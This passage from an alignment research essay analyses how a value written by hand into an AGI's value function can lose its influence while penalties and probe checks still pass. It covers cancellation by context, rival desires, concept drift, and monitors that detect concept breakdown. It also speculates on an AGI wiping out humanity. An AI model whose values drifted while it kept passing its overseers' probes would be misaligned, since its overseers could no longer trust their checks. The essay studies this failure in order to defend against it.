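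## Can the protected value lose its influence while the penalty is satisfied?

Yes, it can. The penalties measure drift in particular weights or scores, but a value affects a decision only as part of a whole thought. The score for "human flourishing" can stay at 10 while another part of the thought cancels its effect, other desires grow stronger than it, or the concept comes to mean something else.

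### Cancellation by context

Suppose the system thinks about human flourishing mostly at town meetings, where residents discuss what they need. The thought has two parts, "human flourishing" and "town meeting", and its value is the sum of theirs. The programmers have anchored "human flourishing" at 10. "Town meeting" starts at 0 and is unprotected, and the rewards support a value of −2 for the whole thought.

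With the earlier settings (p = 0.1, λ = 0.9), flourishing would settle at 8.8 if it were the only value that could change. But when a second, unprotected value can also change, one combination, 10 for flourishing and −12 for the meeting, fully satisfies both the reward and the penalty. Training eventually reaches this combination for any positive λ. The table shows the average values at a learning rate of 0.01.

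| Updates | Flourishing (anchored) | Town meeting | Whole thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| 260 | 9.1 | −2.6 | 6.5 |
| 1,000 | 9.5 | −7.1 | 2.3 |
| 5,000 | 10.0 | −11.9 | −1.9 |

Programmers who watched only the anchored value would see a small dip followed by a full recovery. But the value of the whole thought turns negative after about 1,870 updates, hardly later than the 1,792 that a completely unprotected value took. The penalty contributes to the cancellation because it pulls the value of flourishing back up. This raises the total above what reward supports, and ordinary learning then pushes the value of the meeting further down.

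The same arithmetic let the system learn the true cost of the free clinic without changing the value of flourishing. But a rule that only corrects totals is just as likely to assign the error to a town meeting as to a real expense.

The damage depends on which plans include meetings. If they all do, every plan loses 12 points and the ranking stays the same. But if only the plans that help people involve meetings, those plans lose 12 points relative to the rest. A solitary project worth 1 would then beat a flourishing plan that used to score 10.

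Other meetings can limit the damage. Suppose the system attends equally many meetings about parking, where flourishing never comes up and reward supports a value of 0. These pull the meeting's value back toward 0, and the values settle at about 9.4 for flourishing, −5.7 for the meeting and 3.7 for the whole thought. A neural network can get around this by learning a feature that is active only when flourishing and a meeting occur together. That feature can take on the whole −12 without affecting the predictions for parking meetings.

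### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

Psychologists have long used the same equations to describe how animals learn. Rescorla (2003), in *Contemporary Study of Pavlovian Conditioning*, reviews a model that he and Wagner published in 1972. When an animal meets two cues together, such as a light and a tone, the model changes both by the same amount:

change in V(light) = k · (y − [V(light) + V(tone)])

change in V(tone) = k · (y − [V(light) + V(tone)])

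Here y is the strength that the outcome supports and k is a learning rate. This is the prediction-error update from earlier, without the term for the next thought.

Pavlov found that he could turn a cue into an inhibitor, which suppresses the response to other cues. He mixed trials where food followed one cue with trials where that cue appeared with a second one and no food followed. In the model, the first cue ends up near y and the second, the inhibitor, near −y, so the pair correctly predicts no food.

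Replaying the bare concept can create the same conditions. The replayed examples teach the system that flourishing alone is worth 10, while its experience at meetings teaches it that flourishing with a meeting is worth −2. To fit both, it gives the meeting a value of −12.

Rescorla calls the model oversimplified and in many ways demonstrably wrong, but still useful as a rough description. He singles out the assumption that two cues trained together must change equally, because some of his later data suggest that they do not always.

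### Protection from extinction

When a cue stops predicting its usual outcome, an animal gradually stops responding to it, which psychologists call extinction. A second cue with the opposite meaning can prevent this, an effect called protection from extinction.

Westbrook reports one such experiment in *An appetitive conditioned stimulus enhances fear acquisition and impairs fear extinction*. Rats first learned that one visual cue signaled sucrose and another did not. They then learned that a sound signaled a foot shock, and by the end of this training they froze for more than 90% of the time it played. Over the next two days, all the rats heard the sound without shocks. Half heard it together with the sucrose cue, and half with the neutral cue.

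During these two days, the rats with the sucrose cue froze less than the other group. But when the sound later played alone, they froze significantly more. The sucrose cue had suppressed the signs of fear while protecting the fear itself from unlearning. Westbrook explains this by prediction error. The sucrose cue made the rats' combined expectation less bad, so they were less surprised when no shock came and learned less from its absence.

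For the written value, the signs are reversed. Once the meeting's value reaches −12, it combines with flourishing's 10 so that the system predicts −2. This matches the reward, so no error remains to push flourishing down. The cancellation then protects the written number better than any finite penalty could, and the thought of flourishing still scores 10 outside meetings.

Rescorla describes an even clearer case of learning that survives without showing in behavior. Rats learned to expect food after a cue, then received the cue without food eight times a day for 28 days. By the end, they responded to it no more than to a cue that had never signaled food. But they responded much more strongly to the original cue and a third, moderately trained cue together than to the third cue alone. Rescorla takes this as evidence that some of the original learning remained.

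A context can also switch a response off without having a negative value of its own. In another of Rescorla's experiments, pigeons learned that a lit key predicted food except when a second signal, either a noise or a houselight, came on. They pecked at the key when it appeared alone, but much less when the second signal accompanied it. Rescorla suggests that the animal uses such a signal to tell which of two learned relations applies. A network could similarly use the feature that combines flourishing and meetings to switch a response off.

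Animals differ from the simple equations in at least two relevant ways. First, when two cues appear together, the cue whose own prediction is further from the outcome apparently changes more. In a further experiment by Westbrook, rats were shocked after the sucrose cue and a neutral cue appeared together, and the sucrose cue gained more of the fear. A brain-like AGI that learned this way would assign more of the error to flourishing, which predicts 10, than to the meeting, which starts at 0. Cancellation would probably take longer, and the penalty would have to resist a stronger pull on flourishing until then.

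The other difference is that inhibitory cues in animals generally do not fade when they appear alone. By the equation above, a meeting's value of −12 should rise toward 0 whenever the meeting occurs without flourishing and nothing bad follows. But *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* cites an experiment by Zimmer-Hart and Rescorla in which repeated exposure to an inhibitory cue alone did not weaken it. The parking meetings might therefore repair the damage in a system that follows the standard equation, but not in one that learns more like an animal.

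### Which probes would detect cancellation?

If the probe set contains only the bare concept, none of these methods detects the cancellation. EWC assigns no importance to the meeting's weight because that weight doesn't affect the probes. The probes still score 10, so a distillation anchor detects no change and replay has no error to correct. Programmers could add probes that include the meeting, but different probes detect different kinds of cancellation. The table compares a negative value on the meeting itself with a negative value on the combined feature.

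| Probe | Score at the edit | Meeting at −12 | Combined feature at −12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing alone | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Meeting alone | 0 | −12 | 0 |
| Flourishing at a meeting | 10 | −2 | −2 |
| Flourishing at a meeting, minus meeting alone | 10 | 10 | −2 |

Only the whole thought, flourishing at a meeting, reveals both. If the programmers anchor its score at 10 with the same strengths as before, the score settles at 8.8 under distillation, replay or EWC with the full matrix. Under EWC with only the diagonal, it settles at about 7.8, because contrary reward can spread the change across two weights.

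Anchoring the whole thought, like anchoring whole plans, prevents the system from learning the real costs of a meeting. Anchoring the difference in the last row leaves it free to learn them, but for the same reason fails to catch a meeting value of −12. The programmers could check whether that value is deserved by looking at meetings where flourishing does not come up. If reward supports 0 for those but the system scores them at −12, it has probably assigned to the meeting a loss that belongs to flourishing. If no such meetings occur, the data cannot show whether the −12 is deserved.

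The number of possible contexts is a bigger obstacle. With 30 context features, the programmers would need 30 probes to cover the features individually, 435 more to cover every pair, and 4,060 more to cover every group of three. There are more than a billion combinations in all, and a large network could learn a special value for any combination that occurs often enough. The stored probes also omit any contexts that the world-model first learns about after the edit.

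Taking new probes from the system's current experience would cover these contexts, but someone would have to choose a score for each one. Labeling them all 10 would teach the system that every plan involving human flourishing is equally good, including plans that don't work.

### Rival desires

Even without cancellation, the written value can lose its influence because choices depend on how options compare. Suppose the system is choosing between opening a clinic, with weights of 0.8 for flourishing and 0.1 for public praise, and holding a gala, with those weights reversed. The value of flourishing stays at exactly 10 throughout.

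| Value of praise | Clinic | Gala |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.4 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 12 | 9.2 | 10.6 |
| 50 | 13.0 | 41.0 |

Once praise is worth more than 10, the system chooses the gala. The penalty on the written value is zero in every row, and no probe of flourishing would reveal the change. This is why Byrnes's patch keeps the written value from fading and also limits other desires.

The limit has to apply to the total of the learned desires, not just to each one, because several weak desires can together outweigh a strong one. Suppose no learned desire can exceed 3, but the gala offers music, good food and pleasant company as well as praise. If each of the four is worth 3 and has a weight of 0.8 in the gala and 0.1 in the clinic, together they raise the gala's score from 1 to 10.6 and the clinic's from 8 to only 9.2, so the gala scores higher.

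One way to do this would be to divide the value function into two parts:

V(thought) = 10 · a + b, with b always between −3 and 3

Here a measures how strongly the concept of flourishing is active, from 0 to 1, and b contains everything the system learns from reward. The clinic's a is 0.8 and the gala's is 0.1, a difference worth 7 points. Differences in b can shift the comparison by at most 6 points, so the clinic always scores higher. But b can still decide between plans whose values of a differ by less than 0.6, so the system can learn preferences among similarly helpful plans.

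The same limit restricts cancellation, because b can subtract at most 3 however strongly reward opposes flourishing at town meetings. A thought in which flourishing is fully active therefore scores at least 7, even where reward supports −2, and no amount of experience can correct that error. The system also can't assign a value below −3 to anything unrelated to flourishing, even a real disaster. And the design depends entirely on a, which comes from a world-model that keeps learning.

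### When the concept changes

The concept itself can also shift, which is largely why Byrnes has become more pessimistic about direct values. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he describes how the associations that make up a concept can stop occurring together as the system learns or considers actions nobody has taken before. An action may then fit some of the concept's connotations very well and others badly. Byrnes calls the problem of deciding what the concept should mean in such cases "concept extrapolation".

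He gives the example of an AGI that wants to be helpful and must decide whether to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. A human would think about the question from several angles and notice how each one felt, drawing repeatedly on innate social instincts. An AGI without those instincts might form a preference more or less at random, or dislike every option and do nothing.

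The system might also stop using the confused old concept and build new ones, which would start with a neutral value. This is especially hard for a penalty to prevent, because the old concept would keep its value of 10 and every stored probe could still score correctly, even though the concept no longer appeared in the system's plans. Byrnes suggests the result could be callous indifference.

A concept can change while every probe keeps its score. Suppose the world-model at first recognizes flourishing by health, freedom and contentment, which contribute 4, 3 and 3 to the score. All the stored clips show people who are healthy, free and content, so each clip scores 10. Later the concept comes to depend on contentment alone, which contributes the full 10.

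| Situation | Score at the edit | Score after the concept changes |
|---|---|---|
| A stored clip of a thriving town | 10 | 10 |
| A drug that makes people content but sick and dependent | 3 | 10 |

No penalty based on these clips can detect the difference, because the clips never show contentment without the other two. The programmers would need clips in which the three don't all appear together, with scores that people had agreed on. They could collect these for the drug, but not for situations that nobody has imagined.

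Byrnes gives some deliberately strange examples of where a fixed concept could lead. An AGI that pursued the closest match to its current notion of human flourishing might prevent society from ever changing again, because change would make the match worse. It might decide that an endless computer game about simulated people was a better match than anything it could achieve with real people. If drift left a frozen assessor responding to something unrelated, the AGI might wipe out humanity to pursue that instead. But he isn't sure how bad the outcome would be, and allows that such an AGI might bring about a good future.

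### Measuring the drift

A concept can also keep its meaning while the activity that represents it changes. Continual-learning researchers call this representation drift. Suppose the value head assigns 10 to activity in one direction, and later learning gradually turns the activity for flourishing away from that direction. If the activity keeps its strength, its score is 10 times the cosine of the angle, so the score falls to 8.7 after a turn of 30 degrees, 5 after 60 degrees, and 0 after 90 degrees. Any concept whose activity moves into the old direction will score 10.

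EWC on the value head alone would not resist this drift, because the head's weights have not moved. The distillation anchor and replay can correct it if they run raw clips through the current world-model, as the earlier sections recommended.

The programmers could find out what has changed by testing the system on labeled clips that they never use in training. They would first use the old value head to classify the clips as flourishing or not flourishing. Then they would fit a new head to the world-model's current activity and test it on clips not used for fitting. Suppose the old head was right 95% of the time at the edit but is now right only 60% of the time, while the new head reaches 94%. Then the world-model still distinguishes flourishing from other things but represents the difference in a new way, so the programmers can probably repair the link. If the new head also reached only 60%,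 the distinction would have become hard to read from the activity, and adjusting the old head would not be enough.

The test covers only situations that people can label in advance. For unfamiliar ones, Byrnes is cautiously optimistic that a simple monitor could at least detect that the system's concepts are breaking down. Warning signs would include unusually uncertain value estimates, new kinds of disagreement between separate assessors, and prediction errors that flip between positive and negative as the system considers different aspects of a plan.

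Byrnes has no good answer for what should happen next. The monitor could make the AGI treat any such thought as bad, but an AGI that did this too often would get nothing done, and its developers would be tempted to lower the setting until it became useful again. The monitor could instead stop the AGI and ask the programmers for a score, but he doubts they will have good enough tools to understand what the AGI was thinking about.

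### How well would a learned moral concept extend?

Language models can often give sensible answers about strange moral situations, which is some reason for optimism. In a footnote to *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes expects readers to raise this objection and cite Beren Millidge's post "Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities". He replies that a science-fiction scenario is not really new to a language model, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. He thinks truly unfamiliar situations will still arise, just as an ancient Egyptian could not have anticipated today's world.

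Byrnes also thinks people overestimate how well a concept like human flourishing extends to new situations. The phrase is partly a synonym for "good", so people use their own moral reactions to judge whether some future counts as flourishing, which makes the concept seem to apply sensibly everywhere. An AGI that had learned only the pattern of associations would lack those reactions, and Byrnes expects it to make some surprisingly blatant mistakes.

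A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* is more hopeful, pointing out that models like Claude Opus can already reason about somewhat unfamiliar cases using moral intuitions picked up from text and later training. The commenter argues that much of human morality also comes from culture and explicit reasoning rather than instinct. For most of history, people lived alongside slavery without objecting to it, and few people before the 18th century had moral intuitions that resembled utilitarianism. The commenter also doubts that humans extend their values very reliably, since today's morality would probably look bad to an ancient Egyptian.

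Byrnes conceded in reply that he might have been thinking about the synonym argument in the wrong way. He considers today's language models basically fine, but thinks this is mainly because they learn by imitating people. He expects that superintelligent systems will not learn by imitation, or at least that reinforcement learning will increasingly influence them. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how the future system will learn. In Byrnes's example, the system learns the concept of human flourishing from a lot of human language, so it would presumably absorb many human judgments about unusual cases. It is much less clear whether it would keep applying those judgments after years of learning from reward.

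Another approach is to write the value onto a concept precise enough to have only one possible extension. Byrnes associates this idea with Jeremy Gillen and some other researchers who study "natural abstractions", and says it is "not obviously doomed". But the concept would have to stay precise in every future the AGI could bring about, be safe for a powerful system to pursue single-mindedly, and help protect society against rogue AGIs. He doesn't know of any concept that meets all these conditions.

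## What have experiments on agents and language models shown?

To test these protections directly, researchers would set one value in a trained critic by hand, continue reinforcement learning with rewards that oppose it, and compare runs with and without a penalty. They would measure that value, its effect on the agent's choices, and how well the agent learned everything else. None of the experiments reviewed below does all of this, so their evidence is indirect. Some penalize changes to a critic, but the new rewards don't oppose its old values. Others do reverse the rewards, but the values were learned from experience, not set by hand. The language-model experiments include direct edits, but these change facts rather than values.

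### Penalizing a robot's critic

Maciej Wołczyk, Michał Zając and colleagues gathered detailed evidence on critics by training a simulated robot arm on tasks such as hammering in a nail and closing a window. In the main experiment of their paper, *Continual World*, the agent practiced each of ten tasks for a million steps and then went through all ten again. It used soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm with separate networks for the actor and the critic. The tasks shared most layers of each network but had separate output layers.

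Besides the final success rate, the researchers measured forgetting, which is the drop in success on a task after its training ended. They also measured forward transfer, which compares the speed of learning with that of a new network:

forward transfer = (A − B) / (1 − B)

A is the agent's average success rate while it trains on a task, and B is the same average for a network that starts from scratch. If B is 0.6, a forward transfer of −0.17 means A is about 0.53.

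| Method | Final success | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| EWC on the actor | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.17 |
| PackNet on the actor | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Replay of all past experience | 0.12 | 0.07 | −1.34 |

Without protection, the agent's final success rate was equivalent to doing only one task in twenty. With EWC, the agent forgot almost nothing but learned new tasks more slowly than a new network would have. Every method had lower forward transfer on the second pass through the tasks than on the first, even though the agent had already practiced every task.

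PackNet is a hard protection method. After each task, it selects a small share of the weights (5% in this experiment), retrains them to do the task by themselves, and freezes them. This worked well for the robot, but PackNet needs a task label to select the right weights. A thought about a hospital that helps people flourish has no such label, and its score depends on both concepts at once. PackNet therefore doesn't provide an easy way to protect one value inside a shared value function.

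Wołczyk and colleagues protected only the actor in their EWC and PackNet runs. When they applied EWC to the critic too, performance was far worse. They calculated the importance of the critic's weights with the same Gaussian formula that a probe set would need, so vanishing importance doesn't explain the poor result.

*Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* examined this further by keeping the actor's penalty at a setting that worked well and varying only the critic's, in one pass through the ten tasks. The table extends the distillation results given earlier and adds two penalties on weights. The strengths aren't comparable between columns because each penalty measures drift in different units.

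| Strength of the critic's penalty | EWC | Anchor on outputs | Equal penalty on every weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| 0.0001 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | not tested | 0.25 |

None of the three penalties clearly improved final success at any strength. With the strongest EWC penalty, the agent did little better than if it had learned only one of the ten tasks, presumably the first, which it learned before there was anything to protect. Slower learning also accounts for much of the drop in success under the output anchor. Forward transfer was 0.34 without a critic penalty, but −0.02 with the anchor at a strength of 1 and −0.58 at 100.

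These drawbacks arose even though the tasks did not contradict each other. Each task had its own output layer, so the critic could value the same situation differently in each one. Reward that contradicts the protected value could only make that value harder to preserve. However, the output anchor covered samples from every earlier task, and anchoring a few probes for one concept should have smaller drawbacks.

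Wołczyk and colleagues measured the robot's success at its tasks, not whether the critic kept its old values. An output anchor with a strength of 0.0001 did no measurable harm, but it may also have been too weak to measurably protect those values. Programmers who want to protect a written value need to know whether any strength protects it enough without doing too much harm, which these results can't show.

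### Freezing parts of the critic

The same researchers also trained agents on 100 pairs of tasks to find out which parts of an agent help it learn something new. Forward transfer averaged 0.20 when the second task started with the critic from the first, compared with 0.06 when it started with the actor. Reusing the critic helps, provided that it can keep changing. The next table shows the results of reusing the critic with some of its four hidden layers frozen and its output layer still able to learn.

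| Frozen layers | Forward transfer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Third and fourth | 0.07 |
| Second, third and fourth | −0.28 |
| First and second | −0.36 |
| First, second and third | −0.82 |
| All four | −1.29 |

With all four layers frozen, forward transfer was negative for every pair. If a new network averaged 60% success during training, a forward transfer of −1.29 would mean the frozen network averaged about 8%. This supports the earlier argument that programmers can't keep a value fixed by freezing parts of a network without stopping much of the other learning.

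Freezing the last two layers did relatively little harm, but a score can still change when they are frozen, because they receive their input from the first two layers. Wołczyk and colleagues were surprised that the early layers mattered most, since image classifiers can often reuse their early layers on new tasks. They suggest that the critic learns abstract skills and has to change its early layers to apply them to a new task.

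Soft protection of the critic also reduced forward transfer in these pairs. An agent that reused its actor, critic and exploration policy had a forward transfer of 0.35. Anchoring the old actor's outputs left this almost unchanged, at 0.37. Anchoring the critic's outputs as well reduced it to −0.04, and replaying the old experience with its rewards reduced it to −0.59.

### When does an agent need its old values?

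Penalties on value outputs can help. EWC helped the original Atari agents, which had no separate actor, and penalties that included value outputs helped CLEAR and several of Piché and colleagues' agents. The poor results with SAC may partly reflect how its two networks interact. Training pushes the actor toward actions to which the critic assigns high values, so an error in the critic can lead the actor to choose worse actions. The actor's behavior then determines what the critic learns from. *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that the conclusions might differ for another algorithm.

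Protecting old values is also more useful if the agent will use them again. In the ten-task experiments, protecting the critic's old values could only hinder the agent until an earlier task returned, whereas a brain-like AGI would keep using its old values.

An experiment in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, by many of the same researchers, comes closer to this. A robot had to complete four stages in one run: hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg, and push an object around a wall. It had already learned the last two. One method permanently kept 10,000 experiences from those two stages in the replay buffer, 10% of the total. SAC trains both networks from this buffer, so replay also retrained the critic's value estimates for the old stages. Replay worked better than EWC on the actor and much better than no protection, but an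 output anchor on the actor did best, completing all four stages 80% of the time. So critic replay helped when the old stages were still part of the task.

The exact success rates in the first benchmark also call for some caution. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (2022) notes that the original robot tasks had problems in their reward functions, which a later version fixed. These problems could have changed how difficult the tasks were, but there is no obvious reason why they would make an unprotected critic look better than a protected one. Researchers have continued to penalize changes in a critic, as in the 2026 work by Poole and colleagues discussed earlier.

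Another possibility is to protect the features that the critic uses. Ribeiro, Melo and Dias (2019), in *Multi-task Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on two Atari games, one of them Space Invaders, and then on a third, Phoenix. Each game had its own actor and critic layers, which training on other games couldn't change. EWC protected only the input layers that all the games shared. The agent scored 534 at Space Invaders before it learned Phoenix.

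| EWC strength | Space Invaders after learning Phoenix | Phoenix |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 8,587 |
| 50 | 548 | 5,791 |
| 100 | 439 | 6,243 |

EWC preserved performance on the old game but lowered the score on the new one by about a third or a quarter, depending on the strength of the penalty. The stronger penalty preserved less and allowed more new learning, the reverse of what one would expect. Ribeiro and colleagues trained only one agent at each setting, so this difference could easily be chance, although the gap between 80 and the two protected scores is large. If programmers could give human flourishing its own fixed output weights, protecting the features that feed into those weights would help keep its score steady. In a brain-like AGI, however, those features belong to the world-model, which has to keep learning.

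### Skills that stop paying

Most agent experiments protect behavior. The largest test in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* used NetHack, a game about exploring a randomly generated dungeon. The starting agent had learned by copying an expert program and scored about 5,200 points. It then trained further with reinforcement learning on the game score. All the protections applied only to the actor, the part of the agent that chooses actions.

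| Training after the copying stage | Final score |
|---|---|
| No protection | 647 |
| EWC | 3,976 |
| Output anchor on stored expert games | 7,610 |
| Output anchor on the agent's own games | 10,588 |

Without protection, the agent ended up worse than one trained from scratch, which scored 776. It rarely left the first level early in training, so it practiced that level and forgot how to play the deeper ones. EWC helped, but the agent still finished below its starting score. With either output anchor, the agent improved on what it had learned from the expert. This ranking agrees with the 2026 tests on pretrained robot models, where EWC was also much less effective than a method that used stored examples.

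The most successful anchor also lost half its strength about every 35,000 training steps. Fading makes sense when the starting policy is only a rough guide, and the researchers warn that protecting a poor policy can stop an agent from improving, but a written value needs a penalty that lasts. The anchor on stored games kept its full strength throughout and still raised the score well above the starting level, so a permanent penalty doesn't necessarily prevent useful learning.

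NetHack's Sokoban levels, puzzles in which the player pushes boxes into place, come somewhat closer to contrary reward. Solving them brings no immediate reward, though it unlocks equipment that helps later, and the unprotected agent abandoned the skill for strategies that brought reward sooner. The anchor on the agent's own games preserved the skill poorly because early in training those games never reached Sokoban. The anchor on stored expert games did better because it kept training the agent on the puzzles whether or not the agent reached them in its own games. This supports the earlier case for a fixed probe set.

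But a skill can survive such rehearsal without affecting what the agent does. The researchers tested Sokoban by using saved games to place the agent directly at the puzzle. In complete games, the agent with the stored-game anchor reached an average depth of only 1.7 levels and scored 0.00 on the Sokoban measure, probably because it seldom got to the puzzle. Similarly, a written value could score 10 whenever the programmers probed it but hardly ever influence a plan.

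This kind of loss can begin early. Without protection, the four-stage robot forgot the last two stages while it was still practicing the first two. After 100,000 steps, it still gave high probabilities to some of the right actions for pushing the object around the wall, but its success rate on that stage had fallen to zero. An agent can fail a task that takes many correct actions in a row even if it has forgotten only some of them. If a system's probe scores average 9 out of 10, its programmers would therefore also need to check the lowest scores and the decisions that depend on them.

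The longer the robot had to practice new stages before it reached the familiar ones, the less its earlier training helped. An output anchor on stored examples worked well regardless of the delay, and EWC became only slightly less effective as the delay grew. Larger networks did not reliably forget less, at least with two to four layers of 256 to 1,024 units each. These networks are tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about much larger ones.

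### Rewards that change places

None of these agents received a reward that consistently opposed what the penalty protected. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses* (2018), by Christos Kaplanis and colleagues, describes an experiment in which the rewards did conflict. An agent moved around a grid with a reward in the upper right corner during some training periods and in the lower left during others. A step toward one corner is usually a step away from the other, so the two kinds of period supported different values for the same move. The agent kept its values in a table with a separate entry for each move in each position, so updating one value could not change another through shared weights.

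In one version of the agent, each entry worked like a synapse in a theory by Benna and Fusi and consisted of three linked variables. The agent acted on the first variable, which reward changed directly. Each variable also drifted slowly toward its neighbors, and the deeper ones held their values longer. After a temporary change in reward, the deeper variables can pull the first one back toward its earlier value.

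A written value would need some care in such a system. Suppose the three variables hold memory in the proportions 1, 2 and 4, and all start at 3. If the programmers set only the first to 10, the three will eventually level out at

(1 · 10 + 2 · 3 + 4 · 3) / 7 = 4

without any contrary reward at all. The programmers would have to set all three variables to 10. Even then, a permanent reward for −2 would pull down the first variable, and the others would follow. The value would end at −2, or somewhere between −2 and 0 if the last variable slowly leaks toward zero, as it does in the original theory. The deeper variables are anchors that move, so they delay the change but can't prevent it.

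Complex synapses show their advantage when an old reward returns. According to *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024), a review, Kaplanis and colleagues also gave these synapses to neural networks that alternated between two games. In Cart-pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and in Catcher, it catches falling objects. Agents with complex synapses relearned each game faster after playing the other. An agent with ordinary synapses couldn't relearn Cart-pole at all after Catcher. The comparison included ordinary learning at several learning rates, so lowering the learning rate alone was not enough to match the complex synapses.

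Complex synapses protected learned values and the ability to recover them. If reward always opposes a directly set value, there is no earlier reward that could return and support it, so faster relearning would not help much. Complex synapses might be more useful against the temporary bursts of opposing reward described earlier.

### Facts written into language models

In knowledge editing, researchers directly change some of a language model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a factual question. This resembles setting the value of a concept, because the new answer comes from an intervention rather than from ordinary training.

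*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) reports that some edits to a model's factual answers survived further training and others disappeared. In the examples inspected by hand, the lost edits tended to involve rarer words, such as "Lecanorales", an order of fungi. The researchers suggest that a fact's frequency and how firmly it is established may affect its stability. If the same applies to values, a concept as common as human flourishing might be easier to preserve than an obscure one, but a handful of examples about facts is weak support for this.

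When an edit disappeared, the model often gave a more common word of a similar kind instead of its original answer. Training that taught the original fact again should have brought that answer back, so this looks more like spillover than direct contradiction. A written value might behave the same way. If an edit raised a concept's value from 3 to 10 and spillover then erased the edit, the value might settle near those of similar, more common concepts instead of at 3. Programmers who checked only for a return to the old value could miss the loss.

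Some edits instead began to work only after further training. The researchers attribute this to conflicts between simultaneous edits. For example, one edit might make "English" more likely as an answer and "French" less likely, while another promotes "Russian" and suppresses "English" as a side effect. Later training can disturb this balance and let the first edit take effect. A programmer who changed only one value would avoid such conflicts, but Byrnes also considers setting the value of everything else to zero, which would require a great many simultaneous edits. A test immediately after those edits might not predict what the system would value a week later, even if no reward had worked against them.

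The edit can also damage other things the model has learned. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (2025) compares updating a language model with new facts and updating it with facts that contradict what it has already learned. Adding new facts did little damage, but contradicting as few as 10 to 100 learned facts reduced the model's accuracy on unrelated knowledge to below 60%. This happened at every model size and with every update method the researchers tried.

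This suggests that setting the value in the first place could cause damage. If a system has learned from experience that human flourishing is worth 3, a value of 10 contradicts what it has learned, and so does the −2 that contrary reward later pushes the value back toward. The damage in a value function could be smaller, because the programmers would change one number rather than dozens of facts. It could also be larger, because other values depend on that number through planning and temporal-difference learning. After the edit, the programmers should check unrelated values as well as the one they meant to change.

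*In Praise of Stubbornness* also tests a protection similar in spirit to EWC. When the researchers kept updates away from neurons that the model used heavily, it retained 98% accuracy on old knowledge, compared with 93% under ordinary fine-tuning. This result covers only spillover from new facts that did not contradict the old knowledge. The protection may also restrict new learning, because the neurons the model had used in its original training were particularly good at absorbing new facts.

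Another finding suggests a system could detect a contradiction before learning from it. Simple classifiers used a model's internal activity and gradients, or its output probabilities, to tell whether a statement was new, familiar or contradictory. They were right 95% of the time for pretrained models and 99% for fine-tuned ones. A similar detector might flag experiences whose rewards oppose a written value. Programmers could then reduce the learning rate for those experiences only, much as Byrnes thinks the brain restricts when its detector of other people can learn.

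When a plan turns out worse than expected, such a detector would have as much difficulty as ordinary learning in identifying which part was responsible. If it attributed the result to flourishing too rarely, the value of flourishing would erode, but if it did so too often, the system could not learn that a clinic was badly run. The language-model classifiers had an easier task because each statement either fitted a known fact or did not.

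### Fine-tuning against good behavior

In a further test, on language models, the new training does at least partly oppose the protected behavior. Training a well-behaved model on a small amount of harmful material in one domain can make it behave badly in many others, an effect called emergent misalignment. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways to prevent this during the new training.

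Two of the methods are anchors. One is a KL penalty with a safe model as the reference, and the other penalizes changes in the model's internal features. A third, preventive steering, adds an artificial push toward an "evil persona" to the model's activity during training, which reduces the pressure on its weights to move in that direction. The fourth mixes in examples from a general instruction dataset, which is a form of replay. The fifth, inoculation prompting, trains the model with instructions that request the bad behavior, so that the model is less likely to show it without such a request.

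Kaczér and colleagues judged each method on whether it prevented broad misalignment and whether the model could still learn the narrow harmful task, learn harmless tasks well, and produce coherent text. They wanted the model to learn the harmful behavior only in its own domain, so the defense was not supposed to override the training data on the examples that called for that behavior. Programmers protecting a directly set value do want the defense to override training in such cases, because reward may oppose human flourishing in the situations where the value matters most.

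Replay gave the best results overall, but the choice of examples mattered. The researchers chose which examples to mix in by comparing each one's perplexity under an aligned model and a misaligned one. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A large gap between the two presumably marks text that depends on the behavior at risk, so rehearsing it helps more than rehearsing text that both models predict equally well.

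Programmers could choose probes for a written value in a similar way. They would train a disposable copy of the system on contrary reward, without any protection, and see which scores fell most. If the score for clips of a thriving town fell from 10 to 9, while the score for thoughts of flourishing at a town meeting fell from 10 to −2, they would replay the meeting much more than the town. This test could reveal forms of cancellation that nobody had thought to check for, as long as the copy's training included the situations that caused them. The programmers would still have to decide what score a thought about the meeting should get.

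## What does the protection cost, and when should it be loosened?

Holding a value at a level that conflicts with reward leaves an error that never goes away and spreads to the values of other thoughts. A penalty on weights can also make it harder to learn anything else that uses those weights. These drawbacks may be acceptable if the written value is right and reward is wrong, but the penalty protects a mistaken written value just as strongly.

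### A prediction error that never closes

In the running example, the programmers set the value of human flourishing to 10, the reward supports a value of −2, and the penalty holds the value at 8.8. Each contrary experience then produces a prediction error of −10.8. At a learning rate of 0.01, that error lowers the value by about 0.11, and the penalty raises it again over the next ten updates. This cycle repeats as long as the contrary reward continues.

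As with the distillation anchor, the held value spreads to the steps that lead to it. With a discount factor of 0.9, an unrewarded step just before flourishing is valued at 0.9 · 8.8 = 7.92, while its value based on reward alone would be −1.8. The gap shrinks slowly for thoughts further back in the chain.

| Steps before flourishing | Value with the protection | Value that reward supports | Difference |
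|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.92 | −1.80 | 9.72 |
| 5 | 5.20 | −1.18 | 6.38 |
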